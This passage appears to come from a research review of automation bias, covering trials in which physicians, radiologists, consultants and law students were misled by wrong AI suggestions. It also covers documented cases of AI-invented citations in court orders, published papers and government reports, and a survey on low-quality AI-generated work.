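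Rani and colleagues compare their findings with a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors did worse without AI after a period of using it. That is closer to what people usually mean by lost skill, because the doctors were experienced and the work was real. But the study was observational, so a change in patients, staffing or workload over the same months could explain some or all of the decline. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, have both groups work unaided at the end, and test them again some weeks later. If the AI group had recovered by then, the doctors would have needed time to readjust rather than retraining.

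## Trials with physicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no special knowledge of the subject. A professional might recognise a wrong answer immediately. Someone who had sold restaurant refrigerators for twenty years, for example, would probably question a claim that they last six years. Researchers have tested this mainly with physicians, usually on written cases or stored images with an established diagnosis.

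### Experience and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

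| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still gave it less than half the time.

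A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might not notice what its experienced staff contribute. If the AI were wrong on 5% of mammograms and these rates held, very experienced radiologists would rate about 80% of them correctly and inexperienced radiologists about 77%. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the figures would be 71% and 62%.

The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall in accuracy reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of help from right advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

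*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases and also found that more training strongly protected against wrong AI estimates.

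Experience doesn't always reduce an AI's influence. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions shifted their prescriptions, and the size of the shift was unrelated to clinical experience. This result may differ from that for radiologists because they can check a suggestion against the image, whereas a dose often has no single right value. However, the dosing experiment measured how far prescriptions shifted, not whether they shifted towards a mistake.

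Experts can also overlook what an AI fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. People may be nearly as susceptible to bad advice from a colleague. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

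AI support can still help breast screening find more cancers. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%, and cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common.

### Heatmaps that pointed to the fault

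Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether an explanation could help clinicians recognize a faulty model. They showed cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

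The clinicians then saw predictions from an ordinary model on three cases and from a deliberately biased model on three others. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. This 2.3-point difference between heatmaps and no heatmaps for the biased models could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Without heatmaps, AI advice would lower accuracy overall if more than about one prediction in five came from a biased model (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)).

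Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The heatmaps therefore came closer to a faithful explanation than most chatbot text does, and they showed the fault. But a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model. The clinician still has to work out that bone density is a proxy for age and that the model is using age instead of signs of pneumonia. An explanation that mentioned ice machines would have been easier for the refrigerator analyst to interpret.

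Some of the AI's suggestions to the intensive-care doctors also came with an explanation, which listed the patient features that had mattered most. These suggestions influenced the doctors no more than suggestions without explanations did. A doctor's stated opinion of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations affected that doctor's prescriptions.

### Training in AI literacy

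Hospitals might try to prevent such mistakes by teaching staff how AI fails. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary reference works. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

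Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained the planted errors. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The interval is about as narrow as it would be if 264 different physicians had each diagnosed one case, so it may understate the uncertainty. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

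These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the first-choice diagnosis was right about 62% of the time when the advice contained an error. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

The trial shows that physicians who took the course can still be misled. It doesn't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group. There was also no group working without AI, so physicians who received the flawed advice may still have done as well as they would have alone.

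Physicians may need training to accept good advice as much as to question bad advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested how access to GPT-4 affected physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to Sánchez, the 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources alone, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Training that only made physicians more suspicious would not have closed the gap between their scores and GPT-4's.

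### Traffic lights for doubtful advice

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy applied at the moment of decision. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI use six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians could consult or ignore the recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

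Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw a behavioural nudge, a cue meant to steer people's choices without restricting them. The nudge consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three models of different families.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If planted errors lowered scores about as much here as in the earlier trial, the nudge offset roughly half of that drop. But the score covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting more correct recommendations. The two parts of the nudge appeared together, so their effects can't be separated.

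The traffic light gave physicians the assessments of three other models, so it did more than remind them to be careful. Those models could probably recognise errors that researchers had inserted into otherwise sound advice. They may be worse at detecting mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, since Singh and Pawar found that models tend to miss the same errors. If all three models shared the mistake, the light would be green, and a physician who had doubted the diagnosis might stop doubting it. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how often that happens.

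### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that explanations help experts. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 real cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

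A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. The ranges in the table cover cases with right and wrong explanations:

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
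|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved radiologists' performance compared with working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Radiologists who saw it also outperformed those who saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points and those who saw a ranked list by 9.7 points.

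Compared with a bare diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. They followed 30% of wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% when it gave little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. That fits the comparison with ranked lists, where radiologists followed up to 80% of wrong diagnoses.

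When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if its reasoning was faulty and 90.8% if the reasoning was sound. Few cases combined a right diagnosis with faulty reasoning, so the small difference means little. But there is no sign that the errors made the radiologists hesitate, which they should have done if they were checking the reasoning closely. A false detail can therefore enter a radiologist's report along with a right diagnosis.

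#### A more accurate model

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the researchers told it to reason step by step. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for the first item when it gave a list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore had better advice as well as a fuller explanation, and the better advice alone could account for much of their advantage.

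Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists' odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The advantage disappeared when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with ranked lists and 89.6% with bare diagnoses, compared with 77.6% without AI.

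That check is weaker than it sounds, because the percentages and group sizes imply that only 8 of the 20 cases remained. Given the high scores, GPT-4 was probably right on all eight. The matched cases suggest that the format matters little when the advice is right, but they provide almost no evidence about wrong advice. A better experiment would present the same set of right and wrong diagnoses in each format.

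#### Why ranked lists may mislead

Physicians routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and a ranked list serves the same purpose. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete and discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth. But the right diagnosis was on the list in three of the seven cases where the first option was wrong, so some radiologists must have passed over it.

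The lists gave a short reason for each option. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with non-experts, arguments for and against a single answer seemed to help people reject errors, so seeing evidence against the first choice may matter more than seeing alternatives. Even the best-performing group of radiologists did worse than GPT-4 alone.

### Consultations with simulated and real patients

Doctors in a consultation have to ask for the relevant facts that a written case would give them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors in Spain held with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. At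 least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the right one was among them 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first diagnosis was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice might be smaller.

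When doctors saw a wrong suggestion from the assistant, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. The assistant also ran in the background during the other consultations, and there doctors matched its wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time without seeing them, presumably because they and the assistant found the same wrong diagnosis plausible. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8% figure, although its interval, −2.7 to 36.8, includes zero.

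Across all consultations, doctors' first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion from the assistant in 52% of cases with the suggestions visible and 39% with them hidden. It matched an incorrect suggestion in 21% of cases with the suggestions visible and 16% with them hidden.

The assistant appeared to help most on hard cases and with weaker doctors. Accuracy rose by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 on the easiest. The doctors who did worst without the assistant gained 35 points, and the best had no measurable gain. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because the researchers judged difficulty and ability from the same unaided consultations they used as the baseline. A doctor who had bad luck in those consultations would count as weak and then seem to improve with the assistant.

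#### Physicians' notes in a working clinic

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot with 2,069 patients (or relatives accompanying them) and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three randomly assigned groups, patients answered the chatbot's questions before their appointment. The chatbot then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read before seeing them. The third group saw the specialist without using the chatbot.

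Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4), and patients found communication easier. To look for automation bias, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify from physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance. The groups also did not differ clearly in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

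Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. However, the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone, where physicians could read it but not paste it into their notes. Physicians spent about 15 seconds on each report. Other hospitals could take the same precaution, but the trial did not measure its effect because it had no comparison group that could copy the report more easily.

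A physician could also have adopted the chatbot's diagnosis without copying its words. Of the 111 physicians, 72 found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those valued its suggested diagnoses. If those suggestions were usually right, the notes might look the same whether physicians adopted them or reached the same diagnoses independently. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the physician's in 67% of cases and rarely conflicted with it. In most other cases, the physician had written no diagnosis. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how physicians would have handled a wrong suggestion.

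### Consultants, law students and cadets

In the best-known trial outside medicine, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4 (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher.

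The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong but people could solve by combining figures with interview notes. Consultants were right about 84% of the time without AI, about 70% with it, and about 60% when they also received a short introduction to using GPT-4. The introduction may have made consultants more confident in the tool without teaching them where it failed. Unlike the trial with AI-trained physicians, this one included a group without AI, so it shows that professionals can do worse with a model than alone.

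Recent randomised trials in law have used students rather than practising lawyers. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students did six legal tasks with a tool that retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview reasoning model, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with the retrieval tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. The students therefore left some of the model's false statements in their work, despite their legal training. Today's models are much stronger than o1-preview, so the rate of such errors may have changed.

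A newer trial at the University of Minnesota involved about 100 upper-level students, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. One group could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other only for a final edit, according to the blog of Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says that students who used AI early also did better later, after the researchers took it away. That contrasts with the decline among colonoscopy doctors, although the students' exposure was far shorter. The interview also discusses risks when AI revises finished work.

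In intelligence work, the evidence so far is mostly warnings. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative, but it reports no trial. In the closest experiment, Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with a demographically similar sample of the public. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public sample to trust a mistaken chatbot and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

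West Point had made AI a special focus of its teaching in 2024–25, so training may have helped. But the academy selects its students for academic ability and other qualities that might make them more careful even without that training. The cadets were also answering a survey, whereas an officer or analyst may have to decide within minutes and without a way to check.

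## Documented errors in courts, research and official reports

Judges, journals and governments have issued documents containing false claims that an AI wrote or probably wrote. Public records show how some of these claims passed from one person to the next.

Law professor Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026) that AI errors gain legitimacy as professionals repeat them, until people can't tell them from real knowledge. This happens only if someone who should have caught an error misses it and other people then repeat it or act on it. Courts provide the best-documented examples, because the losing side has a reason to look for mistakes and judges explain in writing what went wrong.

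### Court filings with invented cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier rulings, and chatbots sometimes invent rulings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim in New York, two lawyers relied on at least six rulings that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

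Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026.

The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then to 376 in the third quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The database held 712 cases in the last days of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert's figures imply that it now contains about 940 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin added roughly a quarter of them after the year ended.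 If the third quarter of 2026 is missing a similar share, its true total is about 500, and the apparent fall could disappear.

### Judges' orders that cited invented cases

In a speech in early 2026, Georgia's chief justice, Nels Peterson, said that false citations do fairly little harm as long as judges read the cases lawyers cite (*Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Judges don't always read them. In many American state courts, judges commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2025), so a lawyer's unchecked citation can become part of the court's ruling.

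#### A divorce in Georgia

In 2022, a man in Georgia filed for divorce and notified his wife, who had moved to Texas, only through a published notice. In October 2023, she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited two cases that do not exist. The judge then denied the wife's request in an order that Lynch appears to have drafted, which cited only those two cases.

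The wife noticed this and appealed. Lynch's brief on appeal did not address the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, wrote that the court could only speculate that AI had produced the brief, and made no finding about who had put the false cases in the order.

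The record contained no transcript of the original hearing. Without one, an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The wife overcame that presumption by showing that both cases were invented. If she hadn't checked them, the order would probably have stood because a judge had signed it.

#### A murder case in Georgia

Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft a brief opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge, and did not verify the AI's citations. The judge denied the request in September 2025. Justice Land (2026) explains in *Payne v. State* that the order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

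The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Payne's lawyer also missed the false citations and that the judge signed the order as drafted. However, Law & Crime describes a 37-page draft and a 33-page final order, so somebody may have edited the text without removing the citations.

The errors became known six months later, when Peterson questioned Leslie at a Georgia Supreme Court hearing. Leslie said she did not believe the citations had been in her draft. After the court demanded a written explanation, she admitted using AI, identified twelve more citations in her trial-court filings that did not support her points, and withdrew nine from her appeal brief.

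In May 2026, the Supreme Court cancelled the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. The court also suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months. Five weeks later, the Georgia Court of Appeals criticised another lawyer-drafted order that contained at least one invented case, as Berman (2026) describes in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*. That order also misquoted real cases and ignored binding precedent.

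#### Errors from judges' own staff

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors. In New Jersey, a law school intern in Judge Julien Neals' office had used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting order contained quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. In Mississippi, a clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an opinion. The opinion referred to parties and allegations unrelated to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025).

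ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Wingate said his office had mistakenly published an early draft before the usual review by several lawyers. A second person must now independently review the final draft, and his staff must attach a printed copy of every cited case, which would immediately expose invented cases because staff could not find them to print. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft rulings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

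### Invented references in published research

Researchers can search every paper from a conference or journal for invented references instead of waiting for readers to report them. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did this in *HalluCitation Matters* for 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences and their workshops.

Their software extracted about 740,000 references and selected those that appeared to point to papers in the field's main archives. It then searched databases of real papers for each title, and flagged a reference if no title there was at least 90% similar. The researchers checked the 2,950 papers with flagged references by hand and confirmed an invented reference in 295, or one in ten. Most of the other flags came from problems such as scanning errors, so a journal that rejected every flagged paper would mostly reject papers by innocent authors.

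Reviewers had approved all these papers. The median paper cited 39 works, and two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references. Sakai and colleagues think that reviewers who don't know the cited literature well would find it nearly impossible to spot such references in the time available.

Other audits found the same problem elsewhere. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It found 100 invented citations in 53 of them, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Each paper had gone through three to five reviewers. In biomedicine, Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated references, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports. That is about one in every 31,000 references. The share of papers with at least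 one has risen quickly:

| Papers | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedicine, 2023 | 0.04% |
| Biomedicine, 2025 | 0.22% |
| Biomedicine, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Computational linguistics, 2024 | 0.28% |
| Computational linguistics, 2025 | 2.59% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% |

The audits used different methods, so the gap between fields is less reliable than the rise within each one. The figures for computational linguistics are a minimum, because the software skipped references to works outside the main archives and the researchers did not count doubtful cases.

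A finding may be real even when the reference cited for it is hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. One gave the correct title and conference for a real paper but named the wrong authors, so a reader could still find the paper and check what it reported. When the cited work doesn't exist, the claim it supports may have no evidence behind it, or the author may have had a real source and failed to cite it. The audits counted references and did not test whether any paper's conclusions depended on them.

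#### How later papers repeat an error

Bibliographic databases can copy an invented reference from a published paper and list it beside real ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that this is happening and warns that it may weaken efforts to detect false references. A program that looks up the title in such a database will find it and accept the reference as genuine. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may also copy false references from Google Scholar or a reference manager. An author who has never used a chatbot could therefore cite a paper that a chatbot invented.

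The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in about twenty papers, although no such technique exists. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced it partly to scans of articles from the 1950s, in which software had joined words from neighbouring columns. A mistranslation from Persian, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost identical, probably contributed. When the researchers gave GPT-3 and some later models passages from the old articles, the models completed them with the false phrase. The error began before chatbots existed, but AI models can now pass it to authors who have never seen the scans.

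### Government and consulting reports

In May 2025, the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report that cited invented sources, probably generated by AI. Haber recounts that officials at first dismissed the problem as "formatting issues" and then released a revised version.

A few months later, Deloitte agreed to repay part of the roughly A$440,000 the Australian government had paid it to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a colleague of his and on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

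Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. They may have rested on other evidence, such as Deloitte's own examination of the system, with the false references included only as support. Or nobody may have reconsidered the recommendations after removing the references. A reader can't tell which from the corrected report alone.

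### Medical notes

Haber argues that false findings in AI-written medical notes could spread to other records, research data and treatment guidelines. There is good evidence that AI tools introduce false statements. He cites a 2024 Associated Press investigation into a hospital transcription tool that invented statements nobody had made, and studies of errors in AI-written radiology reports. But these works examine only what the tools wrote, not whether a false statement reached a second doctor's notes or affected a treatment decision.

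Such errors could easily go unnoticed. If a transcription tool adds an allergy that the patient never mentioned, the next doctor has no citation to look up and may copy the allergy into a new note. The patient might correct the error if someone reads the note aloud. Otherwise, to find the error, the hospital would have to compare the note with a recording of the consultation, if it had kept one.

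### Whether repetition gives errors authority

Haber accepts that professionals have always made mistakes, but argues that AI errors spread differently. Ten lawyers who misread the law will probably do so in different ways. If all ten ask the same model, several may receive the same invented case, and each may take the others' filings as independent confirmation. Weaver's experiments on repeated statements suggest that people could easily make that mistake.

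There is some evidence from software that AI models repeat their inventions, and that these can lead to real actions. Programmers often install ready-made pieces of code, called packages, by name. Haber cites a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who analysed 576,000 code samples from AI models and found that 43% of the invented package names came up consistently when they repeated the same request. He also cites a case in which someone uploaded a package under an invented name, and it received thousands of downloads before anyone identified the problem. Some of those downloads may have been automatic.

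The court cases also support part of the argument. In *Shahid*, two invented cases went from a lawyer's response into a judge's order, and the legal system then gave that order the benefit of the doubt. But there is no sign that another court relied on either case. The chain was short, and it ended when someone looked up the citations. The other documents have similar histories:

| Document | Who let the error through | Who found it | What followed |
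|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* order | Trial judge | The wife | Cancelled order, new hearing |
| *Payne* order | Trial judge and defence lawyer | Georgia Supreme Court | Cancelled order, instruction to write a new one |
| Two federal rulings | Judges and their staff | Litigants | Withdrawn rulings |
| White House health report | The commission | Journalists and outside experts | Revised report |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte and the department | An academic | Revised report, partial refund, same recommendations |

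All of these cases went further than an embarrassing filing, because an institution issued the document in its own name. It is much harder to say whether any decision would have been different without the error. *Shahid* is the clearest candidate, since the order cited no real cases. Even there, the judge might have refused the wife's request for other reasons, and the appeal court said it could not properly review the merits. Payne's order was 33 pages long and may have contained enough valid reasoning to support the same result. If the trial judge denies the new trial again without the false citations, those citations probably made little difference to the first ruling.

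Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who submit invented citations still win because they were right on the merits (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). But false citations can cause expensive delays even when they don't change the result. In *Payne*, the Supreme Court investigated the prosecutor's filings and sent the case back without ruling on the merits of the appeal.

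Haber concedes that he can't point to errors that have permanently entered professional knowledge, and argues that nobody would notice the ones that had. That may be true, but it makes the strongest version of his claim hard to test. Testing it would require starting with a known false claim and searching for later documents that used it, as Snoswell's team did with the microscopy phrase. Haber also relies on a 2025 news report to argue that hallucinations become more common as models improve. Newer models have since done much better on Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, and Charlotin thinks better models have reduced the number of court cases.

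### Why case counts do not give an error rate

A database of court cases contains only the errors that someone noticed and a court mentioned. In *Payne*, the Supreme Court's justices looked up a few cases and asked about them, which led to the discovery of many more false citations in documents that a judge and an opposing lawyer had already read. If the justices had not looked up those first cases, none of the false citations would be in the database.

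Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch. A search for the case returns nothing, and nobody can defend it as a matter of interpretation. Someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support a lawyer's argument. Suppose courts catch 80% of invented cases and 10% of real cases that lawyers misuse. If there are 100 of each, the record will contain 80 invented cases and 10 misused ones. A reader might conclude that invention is eight times as common as misuse, though the two are equally common.

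The error in the refrigerator analyst's six-year lifetime figure would be even harder to find, because no official register records how long refrigerators last and no opposing lawyer checks an internal memo. Cases from courts and journals therefore provide little evidence about wrong numbers or faulty reasoning in ordinary business documents. These errors may be more common and do more damage.

It is often unclear whether AI was responsible. *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (National Magazine, 2026) reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, but found or presumed that AI had produced the citations in only 74% of them. Barrister Matthew Lee's collection of British cases, which reached 100 entries in October 2026, includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that an entry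 does not prove that anyone used AI (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

AI is still the likely cause of most of the increase. Haber searched federal court opinions from 1980 to 2022 and found none that used the main federal rule on improper filings to punish a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case. His single search query may have missed some, but it would probably have found examples if the problem had been as common as it is today.

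The totals also can't show how often these errors occur, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. People without a lawyer account for 64% of Lee's entries, compared with 18% for lawyers and law firms, but they don't necessarily make more of these errors per AI-assisted filing. Similarly, the fall from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third doesn't show that the error rate fell. The rate per AI-assisted filing would have dropped by about 60% if people used AI for twice as many filings in the third quarter as in the first, but risen by about 60% if they used it for half as many.

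The research audits start with every paper in a collection, which provides a denominator for an error rate, but they cover only one kind of error. They also omit what authors gained from AI, such as a relevant paper they would otherwise have missed. Court databases would likewise omit a lawyer who used a chatbot to find a real, decisive precedent and then read it.

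## Surveys and field studies of work quality

An employee who passes on an unchecked AI answer saves time, but if the answer is wrong, most of the harm falls on whoever uses it next, as when the refrigerator company signed a lease because of its analyst's figure. Companies rarely publish internal memos, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Researchers have surveyed employees, tested how carefully people review AI output, and analysed software development records, which track every change.

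### The "workslop" survey

In September 2025, BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab published a survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in Harvard Business Review. It asked about "workslop", which the researchers define as content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task (quoted in 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*). About 40% of respondents had received some in the past month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, according to Fortune (2025), and 16% of respondents had received it from someone more senior.

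Recipients of workslop said each piece took them an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Using recipients' estimates of time and pay, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month per worker and over $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the roughly 41% of workers who received workslop (4,100 × $186 × 12 = $9.2 million).

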